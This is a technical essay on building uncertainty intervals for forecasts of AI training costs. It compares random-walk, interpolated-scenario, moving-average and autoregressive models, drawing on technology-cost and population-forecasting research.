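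In the same formula, Epoch AI's costs for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 ($2 million, $40 million and $500 million) give a drift of 1.07, or growth of 2.9 times a year, and a K of only 0.03. That K is too low to believe, because rounding alone could change the costs by more. The three points lie almost exactly on a line, which would happen by chance about one time in eighteen even if the true K were 0.4.

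A longer window gives a steadier estimate as long as the process stays the same. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors fell as they lengthened the window from 4 years to 16, roughly as expected if the drift and K were constant. Analysts of AI training costs cannot use a 16-year window because the usual cost series starts in late 2015.

A smooth historical record, whatever its length, can also produce intervals that are too narrow. Goldstein and colleagues took their steps in life expectancy from two decades of smooth improvement, and got very little variation in future mortality. They called this undesirable because nobody knew whether life expectancy was approaching a biological limit, and the smooth record did not reflect that uncertainty. Intervals based on steady growth in training budgets could omit a similar risk.

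Errors in the cost estimates have the opposite effect and make the interval too wide. If the true K is 0.4 and the log of each year's cost has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the yearly changes have a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 2 × 0.3²), or 0.58. A forecaster who used that figure as K would get a five-year factor of 23 instead of 8.7. If the size of the estimation errors is known, the forecaster can subtract twice their variance from the variance of the yearly changes and take the square root to estimate K. With a few noisy points, the difference may be close to zero or negative, in which case the data don't provide a usable estimate of K.

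The remaining option is to borrow K from other series. Nan Li and colleagues suggest this for countries with death rates for only two years, which are enough to estimate a drift but not its variability. They would take the missing value from a similar country. It is harder to say which series would be similar to AI training costs.

### Faster progress and higher volatility

Farmer and Lafond's data offer one way to borrow. Across their 53 technologies, K is higher where costs fall faster, and a straight line accounts for 87% of the variation:

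K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement in natural logs

They had no prior reason to expect this, but they suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

If the same relation held for training cost, a drift of 0.875 would imply a K of 0.69. The five-year factor in the running example would then be 40, for an interval of $200 million to $320 billion. But Farmer and Lafond also fitted a line to the logarithms of both quantities, and that fit implies a K of 0.46 and a factor of 12. The two fits diverge because few technologies improve so quickly. The running example's drift is higher than any rate in the data, and only DNA sequencing, with a rate of 0.84 and a K of 0.83, is faster than 0.6. The next two, hard disks and transistors, have Ks of 0.32 and 0.24, well below the straight line.

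The selection of technologies may also have strengthened the relation. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 series because the improvement was not statistically significant. Technologies that improve slowly and have volatile costs are especially likely to fail such a test. One of the excluded series, American corn, had an improvement rate of 0.02 and a K of 0.17, about five times what the straight line predicts.

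Even a reliable relation for unit costs might not apply to training budgets. The unit cost of a transistor or a kilowatt-hour falls as engineering and manufacturing improve, whereas a training cost is the total a company chooses to spend on one model and rises when managers approve a larger run. Training cost is therefore more like the quantity of a product than its unit cost. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production seems more likely than unit cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They note that a 1980 forecast for nuclear power based on production alone would have been far more optimistic than one made when they wrote. Their relation is a reason to test values of K above 0.4, but it is not evidence that the K of training cost is 0.69.

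### When the spread is too narrow or too wide

The formula gives a spread that is too narrow when its assumptions leave out a source of error. Positively correlated shocks push the path further from the forecast than independent ones do, and a change in the drift can push it further still. Occasional extreme shocks matter less, since in Farmer and Lafond's simulations, shocks with fatter tails than the normal distribution increased the errors mainly at short horizons.

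The formula also treats today's cost as known. For models trained on GPUs, the error in a cost estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.8 in natural logs. Adding an error of that size to the starting point would raise the one-year factor in the running example from 2.2 to about 4.7, and the five-year factor from 8.7 to about 12.5. The interval needs all of this widening if the forecast is about the true cost. If analysts will later estimate the outcome by the same method, the errors that the two estimates share cancel, and the interval needs less widening.

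The spread is too wide when part of each year's movement reverses itself, as happens when a launch slips past the end of the year or a cost estimate contains a one-off error. These affect only the year in which they occur, but the random walk treats them as permanent and accumulates them, so the overstatement grows with the horizon. If all of the movement in the running example reversed itself and the forecaster knew the trend, the correct five-year factor would be 1.6 instead of 8.7. Real cost data probably mix permanent and temporary movements, and eight yearly changes are too few to determine the proportions.

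## Intervals from interpolated paths

If eight yearly changes seem too few to estimate volatility, a forecaster can instead use random scenarios, with targets drawn from experts' views of how fast training cost will be growing in, say, five years. This method is attractive for AI training costs because it doesn't need a long series of past data. However, its intervals are much narrower than those from a random walk in the first years, and their width in the final year depends almost entirely on the experts' range.

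### Drawing a target and a path to it

Pflaumer proposed the method in 1988, and Wolfgang Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov used it for world population in the 1990s. Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li (2004), in *Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts*, reduce it to its simplest form:

1. Start from today's level and growth factor, and treat both as known.
2. Choose the most likely growth factor for the final year, T, and a range that should contain the actual one with, say, 90% probability. Both can come from experts.
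3. Draw a target at random from a normal or uniform distribution that fits this range.
4. Join today's growth factor to the target with a smooth path, work out the level in every year, and repeat with new targets.

The path in step 4 is a weighted average:

growth factor in year t = (1 − h) × today's growth factor + h × target growth factor

The weight h rises from 0 today to 1 in year T. With linear interpolation, h = t ÷ T. Each path has only one random step, in which the forecaster draws the target.

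Tuljapurkar and his co-authors compare these paths with a growth factor that fluctuates from year to year. In their autoregressive process, each year's growth keeps a fraction ρ of the previous year's deviation from a long-run average and adds a new shock:

growth in year t − average = ρ × (growth in year t − 1 − average) + shock

The fraction ρ is the autocorrelation. If it is 0, the yearly growth rates are independent and the level follows a random walk with drift. The highest value they use is 0.9, which they consider typical of human fertility rates. With that value, half of a deviation remains after six or seven years.

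To compare the two models fairly, Tuljapurkar and colleagues gave them the same long-run average and variance. The long-run variance of autoregressive growth is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − ρ², so they chose a shock variance that made this equal to the variance of the target. In their numerical example, a population initially grows by 2.8% a year. The target for year 50 is 2%, with a 90% range of 1% to 3%, and they simulate 500 paths with each model.

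The two methods give different central forecasts. Linear interpolation takes 25 years to close half the gap between 2.8% and 2%, while the autoregressive process with ρ at 0.9 takes less than seven. The central population in year 50 is therefore about 13% higher with interpolated paths. The spread around the central forecast depends instead on how the yearly deviations add up.

### How the spread builds up

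Let D be the difference between a drawn target and the central target, measured in logs. With linear interpolation, growth deviates by D × 1/T in the first year, by D × 2/T in the second, and by the full D in year T. The log of the level after t years deviates by the sum:

D × (1 + 2 + … + t) ÷ T = D × t(t + 1) ÷ 2T

D is the only random quantity, so

standard deviation of the log level = standard deviation of the target × t(t + 1) ÷ 2T

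The formula is exact if the forecaster interpolates the log of the growth factor, which is the sensible choice for training cost. The formula is a close approximation when growth rates are small, as they are for a population.

In the autoregressive process, a new shock arrives every year and keeps affecting growth afterwards. A shock that has affected k years of growth has changed the log level by (1 − ρᵏ) ÷ (1 − ρ) times its own size. Adding up the squares of these effects and multiplying by the variance of the shocks gives the variance of the log level. For a target 50 years away, the standard deviations are these multiples of the target's standard deviation:

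| Years ahead | Interpolated | Autoregressive, ρ = 0.9 | Interpolated as a share of the ρ = 0.9 spread | Independent growth, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 18% | 3.2 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 15.4 | 42% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 16.4 | 22.5 | 73% | 6.3 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 97% | 7.1 |

In the population example, the 90% interval at year 10 extends about 1% either side of the central forecast with interpolated paths, and about 6% with the autoregressive process. By year 50, both intervals extend by a factor of about 1.3 either side. If yearly growth rates are independent, the interpolated spread is also too narrow at first, but it overtakes the independent spread in year 21 and is more than three times as large by year 50. This happens because independent shocks partly cancel, while an interpolated path that starts to rise above the central forecast never returns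 to it.

With linear interpolation, the yearly spread starts near zero and increases, so the standard deviation of the forecast grows roughly with t² and the variance roughly with the fourth power of t. Tuljapurkar and colleagues describe the variance as growing quadratically, which holds for a sum of t perfectly correlated terms when every year has the same spread. The autoregressive variance eventually grows in proportion to t.

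The shape of the path also affects the spread. If growth moves toward its target quickly at first and then more slowly (h equal to the square root of t/T), the standard deviation at year 50 is 33.8 times the target's, compared with 25.5 times for a linear path. If it moves slowly at first (h equal to the square of t/T), the multiple is 17.2. At year 10, even the quick path has only about half the spread of the autoregressive process.

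Choosing a normal or a uniform distribution for the target has little effect on the standard deviation, but it changes the shape of the forecast distribution. Tuljapurkar and colleagues drew targets from a uniform distribution and got a nearly uniform distribution of population in year 50, whereas repeated shocks produce a roughly lognormal one. A cost forecaster who draws targets from a uniform range therefore gives zero probability to any outcome beyond the ends of the resulting interval.

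### The running example

Suppose experts expect the running example's training cost, $100 million today, to be growing 2.4 times a year in year five, with a 90% range of 1.24 to 4.6 times. This range corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.4 in the log of the target growth factor. The standard deviation is assumed, as K is. The table compares linear interpolation to that target with the random walk. The random walk's intervals include the error in a drift estimated from eight changes but leave out error in K, so both methods treat their spread as known.

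| Years ahead | Standard deviation, interpolated | Standard deviation, random walk | 90% factor, interpolated | 90% factor, random walk | 90% interval, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.14 | 2.0 | $210 million to $274 million |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 2.8 | $390 million to $850 million |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 2.2 | 3.8 | $630 million to $3.0 billion |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 3.7 | 5.0 | $890 million to $12 billion |
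| 5 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 7.2 | 6.5 | $1.1 billion to $57 billion |

If cost followed the random walk, the interpolated 90% interval would be far too narrow at one year, containing the outcome only about 24% of the time. Coverage would rise to about 67% at three years and 92% at five, so the interval would no longer be too narrow by the target year.

The agreement at five years comes from the choice of target. With a five-year horizon, the final standard deviation is always three times the target's. Halving the target's standard deviation to 0.2 would reduce the five-year factor from 7.2 to 2.7, even with no new evidence about cost.

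A forecaster can also draw a target for the level instead of the growth rate, and connect it to today's cost with a straight line on a log scale. Each path then has a constant growth rate, and the standard deviation rises in proportion to time. If it reaches 1.2 in year five, it is 0.24 in year one, which gives a factor of 1.5. This is better than 1.14 but well below the random walk's 2.0. Smooth paths are also used outside demography, as in Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute.

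United Nations population projections show a similar pattern. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared the high and low variants from nine rounds of projections with later population figures. World population fell between the variants about half the time at horizons of 5 or 10 years, but almost always at 15 years or more. For seven world regions, the share was under 20% at 5 years and rose to 40% at 20 years or more. The variants follow smooth paths but have no stated probability, so these figures don't test the coverage of a random scenario. Some of the early misses may come from poor starting data, as national fertility forecasts were already off by 0.34 children per woman in the base period.

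### Where the target range comes from

A narrow target range makes the interval too narrow at every horizon, including the last. Tuljapurkar and colleagues' forecast for the United States from 1997 to 2096 is an example. The interpolated version took its target range from the Social Security Administration's scenarios. Fertility in 2096 ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 children per woman, with a medium value of 1.9, and life expectancy ranged from 79.5 to 88.3 years. The stochastic version used time-series models of mortality and fertility from 1933 to 1996, with the long-run fertility average fixed at the official medium value and no uncertainty in immigration.

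The average forecasts were close, but the stochastic intervals were much wider for every quantity Tuljapurkar and colleagues examined, and the gap grew rapidly after about 25 years. The two spreads converged in the simple example, but here the long-run variances did not match. If the official fertility range covers 95% of outcomes, as Tuljapurkar and colleagues assumed, its standard deviation is about 0.15 children per woman. An earlier version of the stochastic fertility model, whose coefficients appear in the collection edited by Lutz and Goldstein, has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.64. Tuljapurkar and colleagues also attribute the gap mainly to the larger variance of fertility. The US forecast is therefore better evidence about the width of official ranges than about interpolation.

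A forecaster could easily make the same mistake with training cost by using the published growth-rate interval of 2.0 to 2.9 as the target range, although it covers only uncertainty about the past average. Linear interpolation to that range gives a five-year factor of 1.75. This is less than the 2.5 from compounding the range's two ends, because the interpolated paths reach their target growth rates only in year five. Both factors are far below the random walk's 6.5.

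The probability that experts attach to their range also matters. In the running example, the five-year factor for a 90% interval falls from 7.2 to 5.2 if the range of 1.24 to 4.6 covers 95% of outcomes, and rises to 9.5 if it covers only 85%. The effect was smaller when Lutz and Scherbov (1998), in *An Expert-Based Framework for Probabilistic National Population Projections*, turned the official assumptions for Austria into random scenarios. They concluded that it made practically no difference whether the ranges covered 90% or 95% of cases.

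Experts' ranges are more often too narrow than too wide. Lutz, Saariluoma and colleagues (2000), in *New Developments in the Methodology of Expert- and Argument-Based Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, cite forecasting principles that advise widening intervals for this reason. They also want experts to justify each assumption with an explicit argument. Others can examine the claim that better contraception will lower fertility to 1.3, but they can't test a figure of 1.3 that rests only on an expert's authority. Similarly, an expert who expects training cost to be growing by a factor of 4.6 a year in year five should say who would pay for the larger runs.

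Forecasters who set separate targets for the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs should sample the three jointly, with whatever correlation they think realistic. If the components are independent and equally uncertain, adding the three high ends makes the interval about 1.7 times too wide on a log scale, and all three would exceed the upper ends of their 90% ranges only once in 8,000 cases. The National Research Council makes the same objection to population scenarios that combine extreme fertility, mortality and migration.

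### When interpolated paths are too wide

Lutz and Scherbov tested a suspicion they attribute to Ronald Lee, that random scenarios understate uncertainty. They ran 1,000 simulations for Austria to 2050, each with one random draw for fertility, one for mortality and one for migration. They then repeated the forecast with autoregressive fluctuations, using an autocorrelation of 0.8 between five-year steps, or about 0.96 from year to year. The two versions had the same variance in the year for which the experts gave their ranges.

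| Standard deviation of | Paths | 2010 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total population (millions) | Interpolated | 0.092 | 0.340 | 0.682 |
| Total population (millions) | Autoregressive | 0.102 | 0.267 | 0.473 |
| Old-age dependency ratio | Interpolated | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.082 |
| Old-age dependency ratio | Autoregressive | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.070 |

The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people over 60 for each person of working age. For both measures, the interpolated spread is narrower in 2010 and wider in 2030 and 2050. Lutz and Scherbov explain that errors in a random scenario persist, while fluctuations tend to cancel over time. They conclude that the method is conservative in the medium and long term, and see no reason to think this is peculiar to Austria.

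That conclusion is too general, because the result depends on how soon the paths reach their targets. In the Austrian forecast, fertility reached its target in 2010 and stayed there for 40 years, and migration was at its drawn value from the first year. In the simple arithmetic for a single growth rate, a path that takes 15 years to reach its target and stays there for another 40 ends up with 1.4 times the spread of an autoregressive process with Lutz and Scherbov's autocorrelation. Their ratio for Austria's population in 2050 is also 1.4, although it includes mortality and migration. A path that takes 50 years to reach its target, in a forecast that ends there, has about 18% less spread than the same autoregressive process.

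The same happens in the running example if each path reaches its target growth rate in year five and keeps it until year ten. The standard deviation rises from 1.2 in year five to 3.2 in year ten, compared with 1.9 for the random walk by then. The interpolated interval would be far too wide in year ten, even though it was far too narrow in year one.

Lutz and Scherbov accept that the early intervals are too narrow, and warn that this "can be embarrassing to the publishing institutions" if fertility leaves the published range within two or three years. They propose letting the paths spread out quickly at the start and then move in a straight line to the target. In the running example, paths that reached their targets in the first year would have a standard deviation of 0.40 in year one, close to the random walk's 0.42, but by year five it would be 2.0, a factor of 27. Reducing the target's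 standard deviation to 0.23 would bring the five-year spread back into line with the random walk's, but the year-one spread would then be only about half what it should be.

Lutz and colleagues concede that a random walk is probably closer to the real process, but say that the choice of process makes only a minor difference to the outcome. The difference was 44% of the standard deviation for Austria in 2050, but it is a factor of five for a training cost one year ahead.

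### Ranges for average growth

Asking about an average over time instead of a single year can remove part of the problem. *Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Goldstein 2004, in the Lutz and Goldstein collection) bases its fertility scenarios on the cumulative average, meaning the average from the start of the forecast to a given year. A range for fertility in a single year would be too wide for these scenarios, because high and low years partly cancel. The National Research Council estimates that the range for the long-run US average is about 60% as wide as the annual range.

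The log level after t years is today's log level plus t times the average log growth over those years. So if a constant growth rate has the same variance as that average, the log level has the correct variance in year t. Goldstein derives an approximate version of this result for successive generations of a population. Quantities like training cost have no age structure, so for them the result is exact in logs.

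He tested the approach on a stochastic forecast for US women that began in 1990 and excluded migration. Three variants (small, medium and large) reproduced the 95% interval for total population almost exactly, and the age-group results stayed close for about 60 years. This accuracy came partly from two errors that offset each other. The large variant combined high fertility with low mortality, which overstated the range for the total, while the ranges for separate age groups were slightly too narrow.

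The method works well for fertility because the uncertainty in the cumulative average hardly changes between years 20 and 80, so one range can be used for many horizons. Strong autocorrelation keeps the uncertainty stable. With ρ at 0.9, the standard deviation of average growth is 0.62 times the long-run standard deviation of yearly growth at both 10 and 25 years, and 0.53 times at 50. But for the random walk in the running example, the standard deviation of average growth falls from 0.42 over one year to 0.27 over three and 0.23 over five, so a range that fits the fifth year is too narrow for the first.

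Goldstein recommends telling experts that their ranges apply to long-term averages and not to any single year. For training cost the distinction is essential. An expert who gives a 90% range of 1.24 to 4.6 times a year could mean any of the following:

| Meaning of the expert's range | Five-year standard deviation | 90% factor |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in each year, independent of the other years | 0.89 | 4.4 |
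| Growth in year five, reached by linear interpolation | 1.20 | 7.2 |
| Average growth over all five years | 2.00 | 27 |

A forecaster who needs an interval for cost in year five should ask about average growth over the five years. An interval for cost in year one requires a separate question about next year's growth.

### Adding yearly fluctuations

Later versions of the random scenario add fluctuations to the smooth path. Warren Sanderson and colleagues, in the same collection, describe the model that Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov used for their 2001 forecast of world population. Experts choose a central trend for fertility, mortality and migration, as well as a standard deviation around it for each period. The deviation from the trend in a given year is then the sum of the latest 31 yearly shocks, each scaled so that the total has the standard deviation the experts chose:

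deviation in year t = standard deviation ÷ √31 × (sum of the latest 31 standard normal shocks)

Deviations in consecutive years share 30 of their 31 shocks, so their autocorrelation is about 0.97. Sanderson and colleagues say that an autoregressive process with comparable settings would give very similar results, and that the regional data are insufficient to estimate either process. They prefer the moving average because the experts' standard deviation appears directly in its formula. Tuljapurkar and colleagues' comparison covers only the original method, but they call this version a substantial advance and say that newer versions reduce or remove the differences they found.

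Another possibility is to separate slow changes from yearly ones. The National Research Council writes the actual growth rate of a population as a predictable part, a gradual deviation from the assumed rates, and an unpredictable disturbance each year. The same division works for training cost. Suppose the underlying growth rate moves linearly to a target with a standard deviation of 0.2, and every year also brings an independent shock with K at the assumed 0.4. The standard deviation of log cost is

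√[K² × t + (0.2 × t(t + 1) ÷ 2T)²]

With T = 5, this gives 0.40, 0.73 and 1.08 at one, three and five years, close to the random walk's 0.42, 0.81 and 1.14. Nearly all of the spread in the first year comes from the shock, but by year five the uncertain target accounts for about 31% of the variance.

The resemblance arises because the random-walk formula already includes a slow component, the error in the estimated drift. This error acts like a single random draw of the growth rate, with a standard deviation of K ÷ √8, or 0.14, that applies to every year of the forecast. Interpolation toward an expert's target replaces that error with a judgment about how growth might change. Yearly shocks are still necessary, so the forecaster must still choose a value of K.

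### What carries over to training cost

Smooth interpolation of the growth rate delays the spread in training cost, and persistent deviations eventually widen it, as with any quantity whose log level is the sum of yearly log growth rates. The calibration to average growth also applies to training cost for the same reason. The 0.9 autocorrelation and the stable range for the cumulative average describe fertility, so their equivalents for AI training cost would have to be estimated from cost data.

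Other results depend on the age structure of a population. Scenarios can give almost no uncertainty about the old-age dependency ratio, because they pair a large elderly population with a large working-age one. When Goldstein treated the two groups as independent, the 95% range for the US ratio in 2040 widened from 0.39–0.43 to 0.31–0.51. Training cost has no equivalent correction, although the uncertainty in a ratio of two forecasts, such as cost per unit of compute, would also depend on how they are correlated. Age structure also limits his method to about 60 years, because after that uncertain births begin to affect the number of elderly people.

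Age structure also makes narrow early intervals less harmful in a population forecast. Most people who will be alive in ten years are already alive, and most of the women who will have children over the next 25 years have already been born. An error in next year's fertility changes only one year's births, a small part of the population. That helps explain why interpolation reduced the standard deviation of Austria's total population in 2010 by only about 10%. But an error in next year's growth factor for training cost applies to the entire cost. Cost forecasts also tend to cover a few years rather than fifty, so the interpolated interval is too narrow for a large part of the forecast.

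## Autocorrelated fluctuations and near-term uncertainty

The appropriate width of an interval in its first few years depends on what usually follows an unusual year. If yearly fluctuations are autocorrelated, a year of unusually high growth may be followed by another, moving cost further above the old trend, or cost may stay above the trend for a while and then drift back to it.

In the earlier example, the most expensive model costs 50% more than the trend implied. If shocks to annual growth are independent, a forecaster expects next year's cost to be 50% above the old trend as well. If 63% of the shock carries over into next year's growth, the expected cost is 94% above the old trend. If half of the deviation fades each year, the expected cost is 22% above it. Forecasters call both of the last two cases autocorrelation, but carry-over widens a five-year interval and fading narrows it.

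### Shocks that carry over into the next year

Farmer and Lafond extend the random walk by one term:

y in year t = y in year t − 1 + drift + shock in year t + θ × shock in year t − 1

This is a moving-average model, in which each yearly change combines the two latest shocks. The parameter θ (theta) is the fraction of a shock that is repeated in the following year's growth, so each shock permanently moves the log level by 1 + θ times its own size. The correlation between consecutive changes is θ ÷ (1 + θ²), which is 0.45 for a θ of 0.63, and changes two or more years apart are uncorrelated. Farmer and Lafond chose the model mainly for its simplicity, and their series are too short to rule out similar ones.

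They keep the ordinary random-walk forecast, which extends the latest value by the average past change. If the true process has a θ above zero, the error of that forecast is a sum of independent shocks with different weights:

- Each future shock has a weight of 1 + θ, except the last one, which has a weight of 1 because its carry-over falls beyond the horizon.
- The latest known shock has a weight of θ − h ÷ m. It adds to next year's growth, but it also raised the estimated drift, so the forecast already contains a little of the effect.
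- The m − 1 shocks before that one matter only through the estimated drift, with a weight of −h(1 + θ) ÷ m.
- The shock from just before the window has a weight of −hθ ÷ m.

Squaring the weights and adding them up gives

variance of the forecast error = K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1) ÷ m) × (h + h² ÷ m) − 2θ]

K is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With θ at zero, the expression shrinks to the formula for independent shocks.

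The next table applies it to the running example, with an assumed K of 0.4, eight past changes and the same Student t multiplier of 1.895. The middle columns give the factor by which the 90% interval extends in each direction.

| Years ahead | θ = 0 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.63 | 90% interval, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | $108 million to $534 million |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | $137 million to $2.4 billion |
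| 3 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | $200 million to $9.5 billion |
| 5 | 8.7 | 12 | 16 | $480 million to $130 billion |

Autocorrelation hardly changes the one-year interval because K already measures the spread of a single year's change. It widens the interval from the second year on, when shocks start to reinforce each other. If θ is 0.63 but a forecaster assumes independent shocks, their 90% five-year intervals will contain the outcome only about 81% of the time. K still matters more than θ. With θ at 0.63, the five-year factor rises from 4 to 67 as K rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

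For long horizons, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a shortcut, which is to multiply the variance for independent shocks by (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²). This multiplier is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. In the running example, the shortcut gives a five-year factor of 20 instead of 16 and a one-year factor of 3.0 instead of 2.2, so it is unsuitable for the near term.

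Even the full formula is only approximate when the forecaster estimates K from a short window. In Farmer and Lafond's simulations, the approximation was excellent with more than 30 past changes and reasonable with more than 15, but not with small windows. This is partly because a short run of positively correlated changes tends to vary less than the underlying process. With eight changes and a θ of 0.63, the estimate of K² is on average 11% too low. Correcting for that would raise the five-year factor from 16 to nearly 20.

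### The hindcasts on 53 technologies

The value of 0.63 comes from hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond started from each possible date in the cost records of 53 technologies, estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast all the later years for which they had data. This gives 8,212 possible forecasts, of which 6,391 extend no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each forecast's error by the K estimated from the same five changes, which put steady and volatile technologies on the same scale.

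These forecasts are far from independent, because their windows and horizons overlap. Long series also carry much more weight than short ones. The series for American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, although Farmer and Lafond report that weighting every technology equally did not change the results qualitatively. To account for the overlap, they simulated a series for each technology with the same length, drift and K as the real one and a chosen θ, then ran the same hindcasts on it. They repeated this thousands of times to estimate how large the errors should be if the model were true.

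The actual squared errors were about twice those predicted for independent shocks, well outside the simulated range. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors best over horizons of 1 to 20 years. With that value, the errors at one and two years were still larger than predicted, and at one year they were at the edge of the 95% range. The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted pace, so Farmer and Lafond had no strong reason to prefer a model with longer memory.

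They also compared the whole distribution of errors with the predicted Student distribution. They accepted a θ of 0.63 because between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets fitted worse than the real one, depending on the measure of fit. They rejected a θ of 0.25, for which the share was between 0.1% and 1.1%, and rejected zero even more strongly.

Yet the estimates for individual technologies average about 0.25. Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for each technology and excluded eight estimates that had reached plus or minus 1, which suggested that the estimation had gone wrong. The other 45 estimates, 35 of them positive, had a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Weighting them by the number of forecasts gave a mean of 0.25.

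Short series may understate positive autocorrelation, which would explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that 0.63 also reflects errors unrelated to carry-over. For instance, the hindcasts include technologies whose trend changed, and the model can only account for the extra error by raising this value. The follow-up by Lafond and colleagues makes this second explanation more plausible. They studied 51 of the technologies and forecast cost from cumulative production, treating future production as known. Matching the errors suggested a value of about 0.4, but it changed with the window and the maximum forecast horizon. They took this as a sign that the model was misspecified or the process unstable. They used the average of the individual estimates, 0.19, and found the forecast errors compatible with it.

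For training cost, then, 0.63 is better seen as an allowance that made past intervals wide enough than as a measured correlation. A forecaster who uses it and then widens the interval again for changes in the trend will count some of the same errors twice. These tests also used the unit costs of technologies rather than budgets, so a range of 0.25 to 0.63 is reasonable to try for training cost but has no direct support from AI data.

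### Using the latest shock

So far the forecaster has allowed for autocorrelation only in the width of the interval. The alternative is to use it in the forecast itself. If last year's shock was large and positive, next year's growth should be above average, by θ times that shock:

forecast growth next year = drift + θ × latest shock

After the 50% surprise (0.405 in natural logs), a θ of 0.63 raises the forecast growth factor from 2.4 to 3.1. Only next year's new shock is then uncertain, so the one-year standard deviation falls 15%, from K to K ÷ √(1 + θ²). If K is 0.4 and all parameters are known, the 90% factor drops from 1.93 to 1.75. The reduction in standard deviation shrinks to 3% at three years and less than 2% at five, because the latest shock carries over into only one year's growth.

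Autocorrelation can make the near-term interval narrower or wider. A forecaster who accounts for it gets a narrower first-year interval, while one who ignores it gets a first-year interval that is about the right width but centered in the wrong place, and intervals for later years that are too narrow.

Adjusting the forecast for the latest shock improves accuracy only slightly in practice. If θ were 0.63 and the forecaster knew all the parameters, squared one-year errors would fall by 28%. When Farmer and Lafond tried such forecasts on their 53 technologies, the improvement was only a few percent. Estimating the drift from five changes loses some of the potential gain, because an error in the drift also distorts the estimate of the latest shock. But a true θ of 0.25 would reduce squared errors by only 6% even in ideal conditions, so the result is also consistent with real carry-over being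 weaker than 0.63. For training cost, the latest estimate is often the least certain, so moving the center of the forecast because of a single surprising year would help little.

### Deviations that return to the trend

In the other case, the trend is fixed and the series wanders around it. Each year's deviation keeps a fraction φ of the previous one:

deviation next year = φ × deviation this year + new shock

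The population models with autoregressive growth apply the same rule to the growth rate, so their shocks leave a permanent mark on the level. Here the rule applies to the level itself, and the marks fade. After h years, what remains of today's deviation is φʰ times its size. The newest shock counts in full, the one before it counts φ times, the one before that φ² times, and so on. If s is the standard deviation of a shock, the variance of the forecast error is

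s² × (1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²ʰ⁻²) = S² × (1 − φ²ʰ)

where S = s ÷ √(1 − φ²) is the long-run standard deviation of the deviations. The forecaster knows today's deviation, so the spread starts below S. It rises toward S as that knowledge loses its value, and then stops growing.

Comparing this with the random walk requires yearly changes that are equally volatile in both. In a returning series, S equals K ÷ √(2(1 − φ)). If K is 0.4, S is 0.4 when φ is 0.5 and 0.89 when φ is 0.9. The table shows the resulting 90% factors for a forecaster who knows the trend exactly.

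| Years ahead | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | Random walk, independent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Long run | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.4 | no limit |

At one year, a series that returns to trend and a random walk give similar intervals unless φ is small. By five years, assuming a random walk instead of a φ of 0.5 more than doubles the factor. A forecaster who centers the interval on the trend and ignores today's deviation needs the long-run width from the start. This raises the one-year factor only from 1.8 to 1.9 if φ is 0.5, but from 1.9 to 4.4 if φ is 0.9.

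The correlation between consecutive yearly changes is evidence of which case applies. It is positive if shocks carry over and negative if deviations return to the trend, because returning after a rise requires a slower year. For returning deviations, the correlation is −(1 − φ) ÷ 2, or −0.25 for a φ of 0.5, compared with 0.45 in the carry-over model with a θ of 0.63. However, an estimate from eight yearly changes has a standard error of about 0.35, so one series can rarely show which case applies.

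### Where the correlation comes from in compute and cost data

Some autocorrelation comes from how analysts compile the data. If each yearly figure is an average over the year, even a random walk with independent shocks will show correlated changes. Working (1960) described this effect in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, and Watkins explains the mechanism in *The Effect of Averaging Variables*. A January shock affects all twelve months of that year's average, while a December shock affects only one. Most of the December shock's effect appears in the next year's average, so one shock contributes to two consecutive changes.

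When the average covers many observations, the correlation between neighboring changes is 0.25. In the moving-average model this corresponds to a θ of 0.27, equal to the average of the individual estimates that Farmer and Lafond kept. Many of their yearly costs are averages, so averaging alone might explain much of the autocorrelation in the separate series, though not a θ of 0.63. Averaging also makes the measured K about 18% smaller than the volatility of the underlying series. Watkins proposes taking values at a fixed point instead, such as the end of each year. The highest training cost recorded by each 31 December meets that requirement, unlike the average cost of a year's top models.

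Hardware generations are a more substantial cause. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar of AI chip spending was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation grew to a majority of new spending. Performance per dollar changes very little within a generation. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, it rose from 0.80 to 0.81 for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between the first and second quarters of 2023, measured against an H100 at its 2025 price. A switch to better chips can raise the supply of computing power just as suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

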